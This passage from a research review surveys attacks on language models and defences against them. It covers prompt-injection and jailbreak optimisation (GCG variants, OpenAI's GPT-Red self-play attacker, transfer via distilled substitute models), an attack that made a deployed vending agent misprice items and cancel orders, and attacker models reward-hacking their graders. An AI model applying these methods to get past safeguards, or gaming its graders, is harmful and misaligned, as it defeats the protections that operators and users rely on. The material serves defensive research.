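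*May I have your Attention?* has since described such an attack, which uses the finished model's weights but no checkpoints, and chooses tokens that draw the model's attention to the injected instruction. On SecAlign models from the developers themselves, it succeeded 57% of the time with Llama-3 and 75% with Mistral, using slightly longer attack texts than the original tests had allowed. In the same study, GCG's gradients guided the search hardly better than chance. Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, GCG's ranking of possible token swaps scored between 0.50 and 0.52 for agreement with the true ranking, while a random ranking scored about 0.50. GCG's failure against a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence is sound.

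*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's code, work out its assumptions and write attacks tailored to them. This approach raised attack success rates against three other defences by up to 50–60%.

The objection does mean that a company can't treat the 88% as a forecast of how often attackers will succeed, especially against a product that also filters its inputs. Yang and colleagues recommend combining such training with attack detectors and strict limits on what an agent may do. On Llama-3, Checkpoint-GCG succeeds almost as often against SecAlign (88%) as against StruQ (100%), while ordinary GCG with the same number of steps succeeds about four times as often against StruQ (50%) as against SecAlign (12%). A company choosing between the two defences would need both results, because SecAlign still makes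 an attack considerably harder for someone who has only the finished model and a standard tool.

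## Developers attacking their own models: GPT-Red

A developer has every earlier version of its own model, including versions it never released. It can use them to write attacks and then train the model to resist those attacks. This is adversarial training, and its goal is to find weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\; L_\theta(x,a)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a task, $a$ is an attack on it, and the loss $L$ is high when the attack succeeds. Nobody can try every possible attack, so in practice the developer replaces the maximum with the best attacks that some attacker finds. If the attacker is weak or repetitive, the model learns to resist only the attacks it happened to meet.

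*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained for this purpose. Training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Some are indirect, like the hidden line in the résumé. Others are direct, meaning that a user tries to override the application operator's standing instructions. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks of safety refusals, but less.

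GPT-Red sends the defender a limited number of queries and reads the results, as an outsider would. OpenAI has its models' weights, but GPT-Red doesn't use their gradients to search for attacks. Unlike most outsiders, it often gets the defender's token probabilities. For indirect injections, it can change only one tool result or a few unprotected files.

The starting weights differ between the paper's experiments:

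| Experiment | Attacker starts from | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tries against tries with feedback | An internal helpful-only model, with no further training | A GPT-5-series model |
| Small self-play runs | An internal helpful-only model | A smaller GPT-5-series model |
| GPT-Red itself | GPT-5.5 | Earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5 |

The paper doesn't identify the helpful-only model or say whether it shares a base model with its targets. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.6, which GPT-Red's attacks helped to train, continues from GPT-5.5's weights. The experiments therefore can't show whether an attacker has an advantage against a related model. The paper doesn't mention removing GPT-5.5's refusals before the main run either. If OpenAI started from the released version, the result shows that enough reinforcement learning can turn an aligned model into a strong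 attacker, as ADV-LLM did on a much smaller scale.

### Independent tries and tries with feedback

The first experiment used the helpful-only model as it was. In each task, a high-priority message gave the defender a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to make the defender break it. Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of queries. The attacker either made independent attempts or made them in sequence, reading the defender's replies and revising its attack.

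More queries helped in both cases, but the attacker with feedback broke more of the tasks, and its lead grew with the number of queries. For example, if each of ten independent tries has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18%. If feedback adds two percentage points with each try, so that the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one success is 69%.

When Beetham and colleagues ran PAIR against GPT-3.5, feedback added little, but the attacker model had few rounds and an easy target. OpenAI's attackers can also write and run programs. In one task, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values, and in another it tested several wordings of an attack in parallel.

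### Self-play with several defenders

Reinforcement learning trains GPT-Red and its defenders together. Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The training system picks a defender, a place to insert the attack, and a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The system checks that the attack is valid, inserts it, and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so it earns no reward by refusing to work.

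In the small self-play runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender, so the attacker hadn't forgotten old strategies while learning new ones. Defenders trained through self-play also improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against an attacker whose weights never changed.

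With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. The researchers therefore used several defenders, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. To test this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

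### Rewards and invalid attacks

A program can often check whether a prompt injection succeeded, for instance by looking for the PIN in the defender's answer. Jailbreaks are harder to score, so the researchers use a rubric that measures how close an answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Unlike a score of only 0 or 1, a graded score gives the attacker credit for partial progress.

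Two filters keep the attacker from earning rewards for useless jailbreaks. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask to change its form, such as by translating it, because the answer would give the user no new information. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation. For prompt injections, automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't, and those attacks earn no reward.

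The attackers still found gaps in the scoring. One system message prohibited the defender from using Unicode symbols or pictograms, so the attacker requested a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. This is the same kind of reward hacking that Casper and colleagues saw in their generators, and training a defender on these cases teaches it little about security.

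### How strong is the attacker?

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, compares it with human red-teamers on scenarios that came from a public prompt injection competition and were not part of its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Being able to test attacks explains part of the difference. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it had to write one attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query GPT-5.1, though not as well as GPT-Red. However, the scenarios were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

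The paper's summary describes GPT-Red as reliably breaking OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. The results section makes a weaker claim, reporting "non-trivial" success rates against every model in its training. When the researchers replayed a set of its attacks on GPT versions not used in that training, they succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often.

GPT-Red also attacked a deployed AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack on a simulation, then used it on the real agent. It got an expensive item repriced at $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This resembles an attack prepared on a parent model, except that the simulation closely imitated the whole system. An outsider with only the parent's weights would have to guess the agent's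 instructions and tools.

### What adversarial training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's prompt injections to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. To test whether the model could also resist attacks it hadn't seen, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks on these tests. It also resisted every human-written attack from the competition. The grader had marked one of these as successful, but a manual check found that it had failed.

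The largest improvement was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the injected text imitates the defending model's reasoning. The project discovered these attacks early. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to the training of several models between the two, so the final version doesn't account for the whole gain.

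OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is compatible with the much weaker results on the held-out attacks, because the 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including poor ones, while the researchers chose the held-out attacks for their strength. At a rate of 0.05%, an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts should still expect about one success.

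A model's resistance to prompt injection is a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports separate tests of the two. The score on known injections in search results and function calls rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. OpenAI ran the jailbreak test without the classifiers that protect the product, so it measures the model's own refusals.

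The jailbreak results probably didn't change because the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's prompt injections, and GPT-Red itself had practised less on jailbreaks. These results therefore don't show that self-play fails against jailbreaks.

### Self-RedTeam: one model on both sides

A smaller project did apply self-play to jailbreaks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026, first posted in 2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the two roles always share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. Each role reasons privately before it answers.

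The method rests on a theorem about an idealised game. The attacker picks a prompt and the defender answers. An unsafe answer scores $-1$, a refusal scores 0, and other safe answers score between 0 and 1. The defender wants a high average score and the attacker a low one. According to the theorem, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

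The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some prompt draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and give the defender a score of $-1$, so the defender's equilibrium score can't be higher than that. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would do better by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, which can be wrong. The proof assumes the defender has one fixed answer to each prompt, but chat models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. A defender can meet that condition while giving an unsafe answer 30% of the time, because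 if its other answers are worth 0.5, its average is 0.05.

A defender that refuses everything is safe but useless. In training, the attacker therefore rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, and wins if the defender refuses a harmless one. Liu and colleagues treat this as a constraint on the defender and argue that the theorem still applies unchanged. Their argument needs the added assumption that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, because their proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint forbids.

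The practical results don't depend on the theorem. The table shows how often attacks and plain harmful requests succeeded before and after training:

| Test | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 74.2% → 37.2% | 67.5% → 21.4% |
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 13.1% → 6.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% |
| WildGuardTest, plain harmful requests | 2.2% → 0% | 6.3% → 0.3% |

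The paper's headline improvement of "up to 95%" appears to come from the fall from 6.3% to 0.3% on plain requests, most of which Llama already refused. The disguised requests are a harder test, but they come from the same collection as the requests the attacker rewrote in training. Attacks that adapt to the target provide better evidence. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell only from 76% to 66%.

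Self-play also worked better than training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. With the same additional training on ordinary conversations, the Qwen model trained on fixed attacks complied with 50.5% of the disguised requests, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The Llama model improved, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests that looked harmful (93.6%, down from 98.4%) and followed ordinary instructions less well.

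Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. Of its attacks, 86.3% used a single tactic, and many involved disinformation campaigns even when the original request was about something else. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. The generator of Perez and colleagues had also lost variety in a similar way. Together with OpenAI's experiments on attackers trained on their own, these results suggest that training against a defender that keeps changing is a reliable way to keep an attacker from repeating itself.

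When the same weights are trained as both attacker and defender, anyone who downloads the finished defender could try giving it the attacker's instructions. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products to avoid releasing the attacker's skills.

### How Anthropic used helpful-only models

Developers can also use attacks to train a separate filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers that screen a Claude model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A list of plain-language rules, called the constitution, defines which content to allow or block.

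The classifiers need many harmful and harmless examples, and an ordinary Claude model would refuse to write the harmful ones. The researchers therefore used a helpful-only model to write requests covering the categories in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. They also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it invent new attacks, which they added to the training data.

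The researchers also used helpful-only models to set the standard for grading attacks. They collected these models' answers to each test question and turned the key points into a rubric. A jailbreak counted as successful if its answer scored at least half the average for helpful-only answers, which is a stricter test than checking whether the model refused.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a product. A later version, with a constitution about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks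 from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The helpful-only model also served as a control. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, only about 16% succeeded on the helpful-only model, compared with 14% on the ordinary Claude model and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most of the prompts therefore failed for reasons other than refusal, probably because people had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers no longer contained the harmful details. Without the control, a tester might have credited safety training with nearly all of the 86% that failed on the ordinary model.

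Attackers have since found ways around these classifiers, such as splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or having the model write its answer in a code that makes sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate filters with one that reads the question and the answer together. The final system also uses linear probes on the model's internal activations, and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it, although experts with automated tools had found some for an intermediate version.

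### An outside test of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin had no access to Anthropic's helpful-only models and instead used refusal-free open models to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. According to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), Nicola Franco led the study, which the institute's AI Security Lab published on 15 June 2026. The main attacker, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had access only to the Claude models' answers, not to their weights or token probabilities.

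The study used 7,826 harmful requests. The June version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, counted an attack as successful if two of three judge models agreed, and the strongest attack broke Opus 4.8 on about 11% of the requests. One judge counted nearly every answer as a success, so an attack usually needed only one more vote. A later revision, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), required four of five judges to agree. Under this stricter rule, the strongest attack, TAP, succeeded on 8.52% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.02% of those to Fable 5.

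Simple disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it up, succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, out of nearly 47,000 attempts on each. TAP's successes usually came within the first one or two rounds of revision.

TAP's lower success rate on Fable 5 mostly reflects how often the model gave no answer. Across TAP and PAP, the persuasion attack, Fable 5 answered 56.1% of the attack prompts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP succeeded about equally often, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. PAP still succeeded much less often on Fable 5 (0.69%, against 3.07% on Opus 4.8), so answering fewer prompts doesn't fully explain Fable 5's advantage there. These comparisons are only approximate, because the two models answered different prompts.

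The true rates could be higher, because the judges reviewed only answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, and the scorer may have missed harmful ones. The rates could also be lower if the judges confirmed jailbreaks too readily, since Franco checked only small samples of the confirmed jailbreaks by hand.

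## Why attacks carry over between related models

GCG suffixes transferred best to fine-tuned versions of the model they were built on, but LIAR's untrained generators were not clearly more effective against related models. To explain transfer, researchers have examined the models' internal representations, the hidden states that each layer produces for a prompt.

### Comparing two models from the inside

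Many 7-billion-parameter models represent a prompt's last token as 4,096 numbers at each layer. If two models were trained separately, the 17th number in one has no particular connection to the 17th in the other. Most similarity measures therefore compare how the two models arrange the same set of prompts.

One method finds each prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the prompts whose vectors lie closest to its own. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all prompt-neighbour pairs in the two models, their similarity is

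$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

With $k = 100$, a score of 0.28 means that on average about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, since $44/(100+100-44) \approx 0.28$.

Another method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses distances of every size. For each model, subtract the average vector from every prompt's vector, then make a table $K$ of the dot products between all pairs of prompts. The score is

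$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_1)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_2K_2)}},$$

which is 1 if the two tables are proportional and close to 0 if they have little in common. Neither score changes if one rotates all of a model's vectors together. Cosine similarity, which compares two models' vectors for the same prompt number by number, does change.

### Strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*). They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model.

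They define a prompt's strength on a model as the average StrongREJECT score of its ten answers, and count the prompt as a success if the best answer scores at least 0.5. A single answer would have been unreliable, because for nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included both the lowest and highest possible scores. They measured similarity between models by comparing nearest neighbours among 10,000 harmless instructions, so that the similarity score wouldn't simply reflect shared refusals.

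For each pair of models, the researchers then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. Guessing gives 0.5. The prediction was better for more similar models and never poor for highly similar pairs. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

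AUROC can be high even when few attacks succeed, because two very resistant models can be vulnerable to nearly the same few prompts. The researchers measured similarity at the depth that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look a little stronger than it is.

### Making a substitute more like the target

Similarity may correlate with transfer without causing it, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity directly. They trained a student model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process called distillation. To preserve the student's refusals, they mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests. They sent the target no harmful requests during this training.

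They did this for three pairs of models from different families. The largest gain came from training Qwen2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B, which raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Most of the increase came early in training. After training, in all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the target.

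Neither the prompts nor the target changed, so this improvement comes entirely from using the student to select more of the prompts that would work. The researchers therefore also ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes from the distilled students transferred better. This is good evidence that training on the target's answers helps an attacker. A student trained on a third model's answers would be a useful control, to check that the gain comes from resembling the target and not from the extra training.

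An attacker who doesn't have the parent could use this method to make a substitute with ordinary, harmless queries. The method would probably help less with a close relative, since distillation within a family, for example from a larger Llama 3 model to a smaller one, hardly changed the similarity.

### Weak judges exaggerate transfer

In these experiments, weaker judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak just because the model hadn't refused. Angell and colleagues warn that such judges significantly overestimate transfer. The errors are especially misleading when the same prompt produces nonsense on both models. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts actually jailbreak the parent and 20 of those also jailbreak the target, so half carry over. If another 30 prompts produce nonsense on both models and the judge counts those as jailbreaks too, it will report 70 successes on the parent and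 50 on both, and 71% will seem to carry over.

Adversarial suffixes produce a lot of nonsense. In *AnchorRep*, a study of a defence against transfer, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) gave several judges 100 garbled answers from GCG attacks. WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, wrongly marked 71 of them as harmful. Filtering out gibberish first removed all of these errors.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that StrongREJECT also counts many harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. Since Angell and colleagues require only one high score out of ten, their success counts may be too high as well.

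### What a transferable suffix does

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses the refusal direction to examine how an attack gets past a refusal, which similarity scores don't explain. Earlier work had found this direction by subtracting a model's average vector for harmless prompts from its average vector for harmful ones. Adding the direction to a model's internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones.

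Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the model's internal state after a harmful request, and $a_s$ its state after the same request with a suffix. The researchers define the suffix's push as

$$a \cdot v - a_s \cdot v.$$

If the request scores 10 along the refusal direction and the suffix lowers this to 4, the push is 6. They also measured how far the suffix moved the state in all other directions (the orthogonal shift) and how strongly the request pointed towards refusal without the suffix.

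On each of four chat models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. In a regression with all three factors, a larger push was associated with more success on every model. With the other factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5 3B and about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B. That would raise a 2% chance of success to about 30% on Qwen and 6% on Llama. On Vicuna, the request's initial alignment with refusal mattered even more than the push. The orthogonal shift helped on two models and hurt on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the one it was tried on had little effect.

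Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 also often worked on Qwen, and a larger push again predicted success. Suffixes made on Qwen broke Llama 3.2 so rarely that the regression showed no significant effects. A source model that is harder to break may therefore produce more useful suffixes. This would help an attacker whose target lost some of its parent's refusals in fine-tuning, but these experiments did not test that case.

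A large push may also be an early sign that the model is about to comply, rather than a cause. To test this, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and rewarding the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test. Too strong a reward made the attack worse. They also reworded requests to change how closely they aligned with refusal. Suffixes worked slightly less often on wordings closer to refusal, with correlations of only −0.08 and −0.18 on two models. These interventions support the explanation, but the practical gains are small.

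### Attacks on inputs and on internal states

Gupta and colleagues explain why some attacks need much closer similarity than others. Consider a network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input $x$ and $w$ turns this into an output. A second network uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ as its representation and $Q^\top w$ as its output weights, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input:

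$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation, the output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ in the first network and by $w \cdot Q\delta$ in the second. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the most effective vector of its size for the first network, the average size of its effect on the second is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first. For $H = 4{,}096$, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

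Real models differ by more than a rotation, as the paper acknowledges. But image classifiers trained on the same data from different random seeds behaved much as the theory predicts. Altered images fooled several of them, while direct changes to one classifier's internal layers mostly failed on the others.

The theory also fits the earlier results for soft prompts, which transferred reliably only among fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model. Any two of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 and a CKA above 0.99. Independently trained models had cosine similarities below 0.05, although some pairs also had a CKA as high as 0.99. CKA ignores rotation, so it can't show whether a vector from one model will have the same effect in another. Cosine similarity detects rotation, so it is the more useful measure for soft prompts. The theory classes images as internal-state attacks because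 each model's projector converts them differently. Images also transferred mainly between very similar models.

### From a parent to its descendants

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the effect of ancestry. The researchers took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, three from each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave each base model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. They then compared how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

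| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Shared weights matter much more than shared data. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with the same random seed on different hardware, the new model was barely more similar to the original than a model trained with a different seed.

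How much shared ancestry matters in practice depends on the attack. Among 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs of models from separate training runs on the same data. Yet the top tenth of prompts for one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. Strong prompts work on most models, while ancestry has more influence on which template works best. This may be why PGP's readable prompts often worked even when they came from a model that wasn't the target's parent.

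Chang and colleagues compared siblings with the same safety data, not a parent with a company's fine-tune. Wertheizer and colleagues' results include a real parent and descendant, the chat model OpenChat and Starling, which its developers made by training OpenChat further with reinforcement learning. GCG suffixes built on OpenChat broke Starling on 78% of requests, about as often as suffixes built on Starling itself (75%). Suffixes built on 17 other models worked on 34% to 58%. This is only one pair, but it shows that an aligned parent can be as useful to GCG as the target itself.

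Belonging to the same model family is a less reliable guide. Across 26 pairs within three families, Wertheizer and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.91 between CKA and GCG transfer. This fell to 0.78 when they included Hermes-2, a Mistral-based model on which suffixes from related models often failed. Between families, the correlation was −0.34. The high correlation within families may partly reflect differences in safety training, since the Mistral-based models were extremely similar and easy to jailbreak. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts built on Qwen2.5-14B transferred to Llama-3.1-8B 41% of the time and to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B 38% of the time, but cautions that its results don't show that family similarity causes transfer.

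For an attacker who has the parent, the evidence suggests the following:

| Change between parent and target | Probable effect on the attack | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning on general data | Many text attacks survive, and soft prompts can too | Measured by Tan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues |
| Further reinforcement learning for better answers | GCG suffixes can survive almost intact | Measured on OpenChat and Starling |
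| Long training on code or agent tasks | Soft prompts and odd-token suffixes should weaken before strong, readable prompts do | Inferred |
| Training that changes how the model represents harmful requests | Most old suffixes fail | Measured by Wertheizer and colleagues |
| Replacing the base model with one from a new pretraining run | The best prompts change, but many strong ones still work | Measured on small models by Chang and colleagues |

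The amount of fine-tuning is probably a poor predictor, by itself, of whether an attack will carry over. A short run aimed at harmful requests may break an attack that might survive a longer run with no effect on how the model responds to them. The probe that uses the parent model's hidden states to predict transfer is consistent with this view, but it doesn't show which weight changes make an attack prompt fail.

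Gupta and colleagues suggest that shuffling a model's weights might also stop internal-state attacks. But if the shuffle leaves the model's outputs unchanged, it can only stop vectors inserted directly into the model. Attacks sent to the product as text or images would work as before.

### AnchorRep

AnchorRep tries to prevent transfer by changing a model's representations of harmful prompts. The developer chooses a second model, the anchor, and trains a small LoRA adapter to reduce the similarity (measured by CKA) between the two models' representations of those prompts. Other terms in the training loss teach the model to refuse harmful prompts and keep its harmless answers close to the original model's. The anchor doesn't have to be a related model, and in their final versions Wertheizer and colleagues always used one from another family because those worked best. Training uses 30 harmful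 prompts and no attacks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

The researchers tested five defended models with 2,000 GCG prompts built on 20 source models. The attack success rate fell most for Mistral-7B, from 36% to 1.1%. The other four models had rates of only 1% to 3% before the defence, so their results are much weaker evidence. On HarmBench requests, the rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0% for Mistral-7B but rose from 5.4% to 6.4% for Qwen-1.5-14B.

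The set includes suffixes built on the original, undefended Mistral, so it tests attacks from a parent model. Those suffixes succeeded on 77% of requests before the defence and 2% afterwards.

The AnchorRep defence affected normal use only modestly on most tests. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. None of the defended models gave garbled answers to harmless requests, whereas the circuit breakers defence garbled 77% of such answers on Llama-3. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, AnchorRep's changes to refusal rates ranged from a 7.7-point drop to a 6.2-point rise. On a second test of this kind, Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

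Moving away from the anchor may not be what stops the attacks. When the researchers removed that part of the training on Mistral, the success rate of transferred attacks was still 0%, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous was 32 percentage points higher. The remaining training was evidently enough to block the attacks, and in that comparison the anchor mainly limited unnecessary refusals.

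Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five attacks with full access to the defended weights. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, but many attacks still worked. GCG broke the defended Mistral on 40% of requests, down from 76%, and TAP broke it on 58%, the same as before. Attacks that altered the model's input vectors directly still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time.

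None of these attacks used knowledge of the anchor. The researchers acknowledge that someone with both models could look for prompts that avoid the defence, but they leave a full attack to future work. They trained two versions of Llama-3 with two anchors each to make such an attack harder. Transferred attacks succeeded against these versions at most 0.6% of the time, but those attacks used the same ready-made suffixes as before.

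An attacker might not need the defended model's weights. The defense's code is public and training is cheap, so someone with the weights from before fine-tuning could train a defended copy and build prompts on that. A similar approach worked for Checkpoint-GCG, where a suffix built on comparable defended models often broke Meta's defended model.
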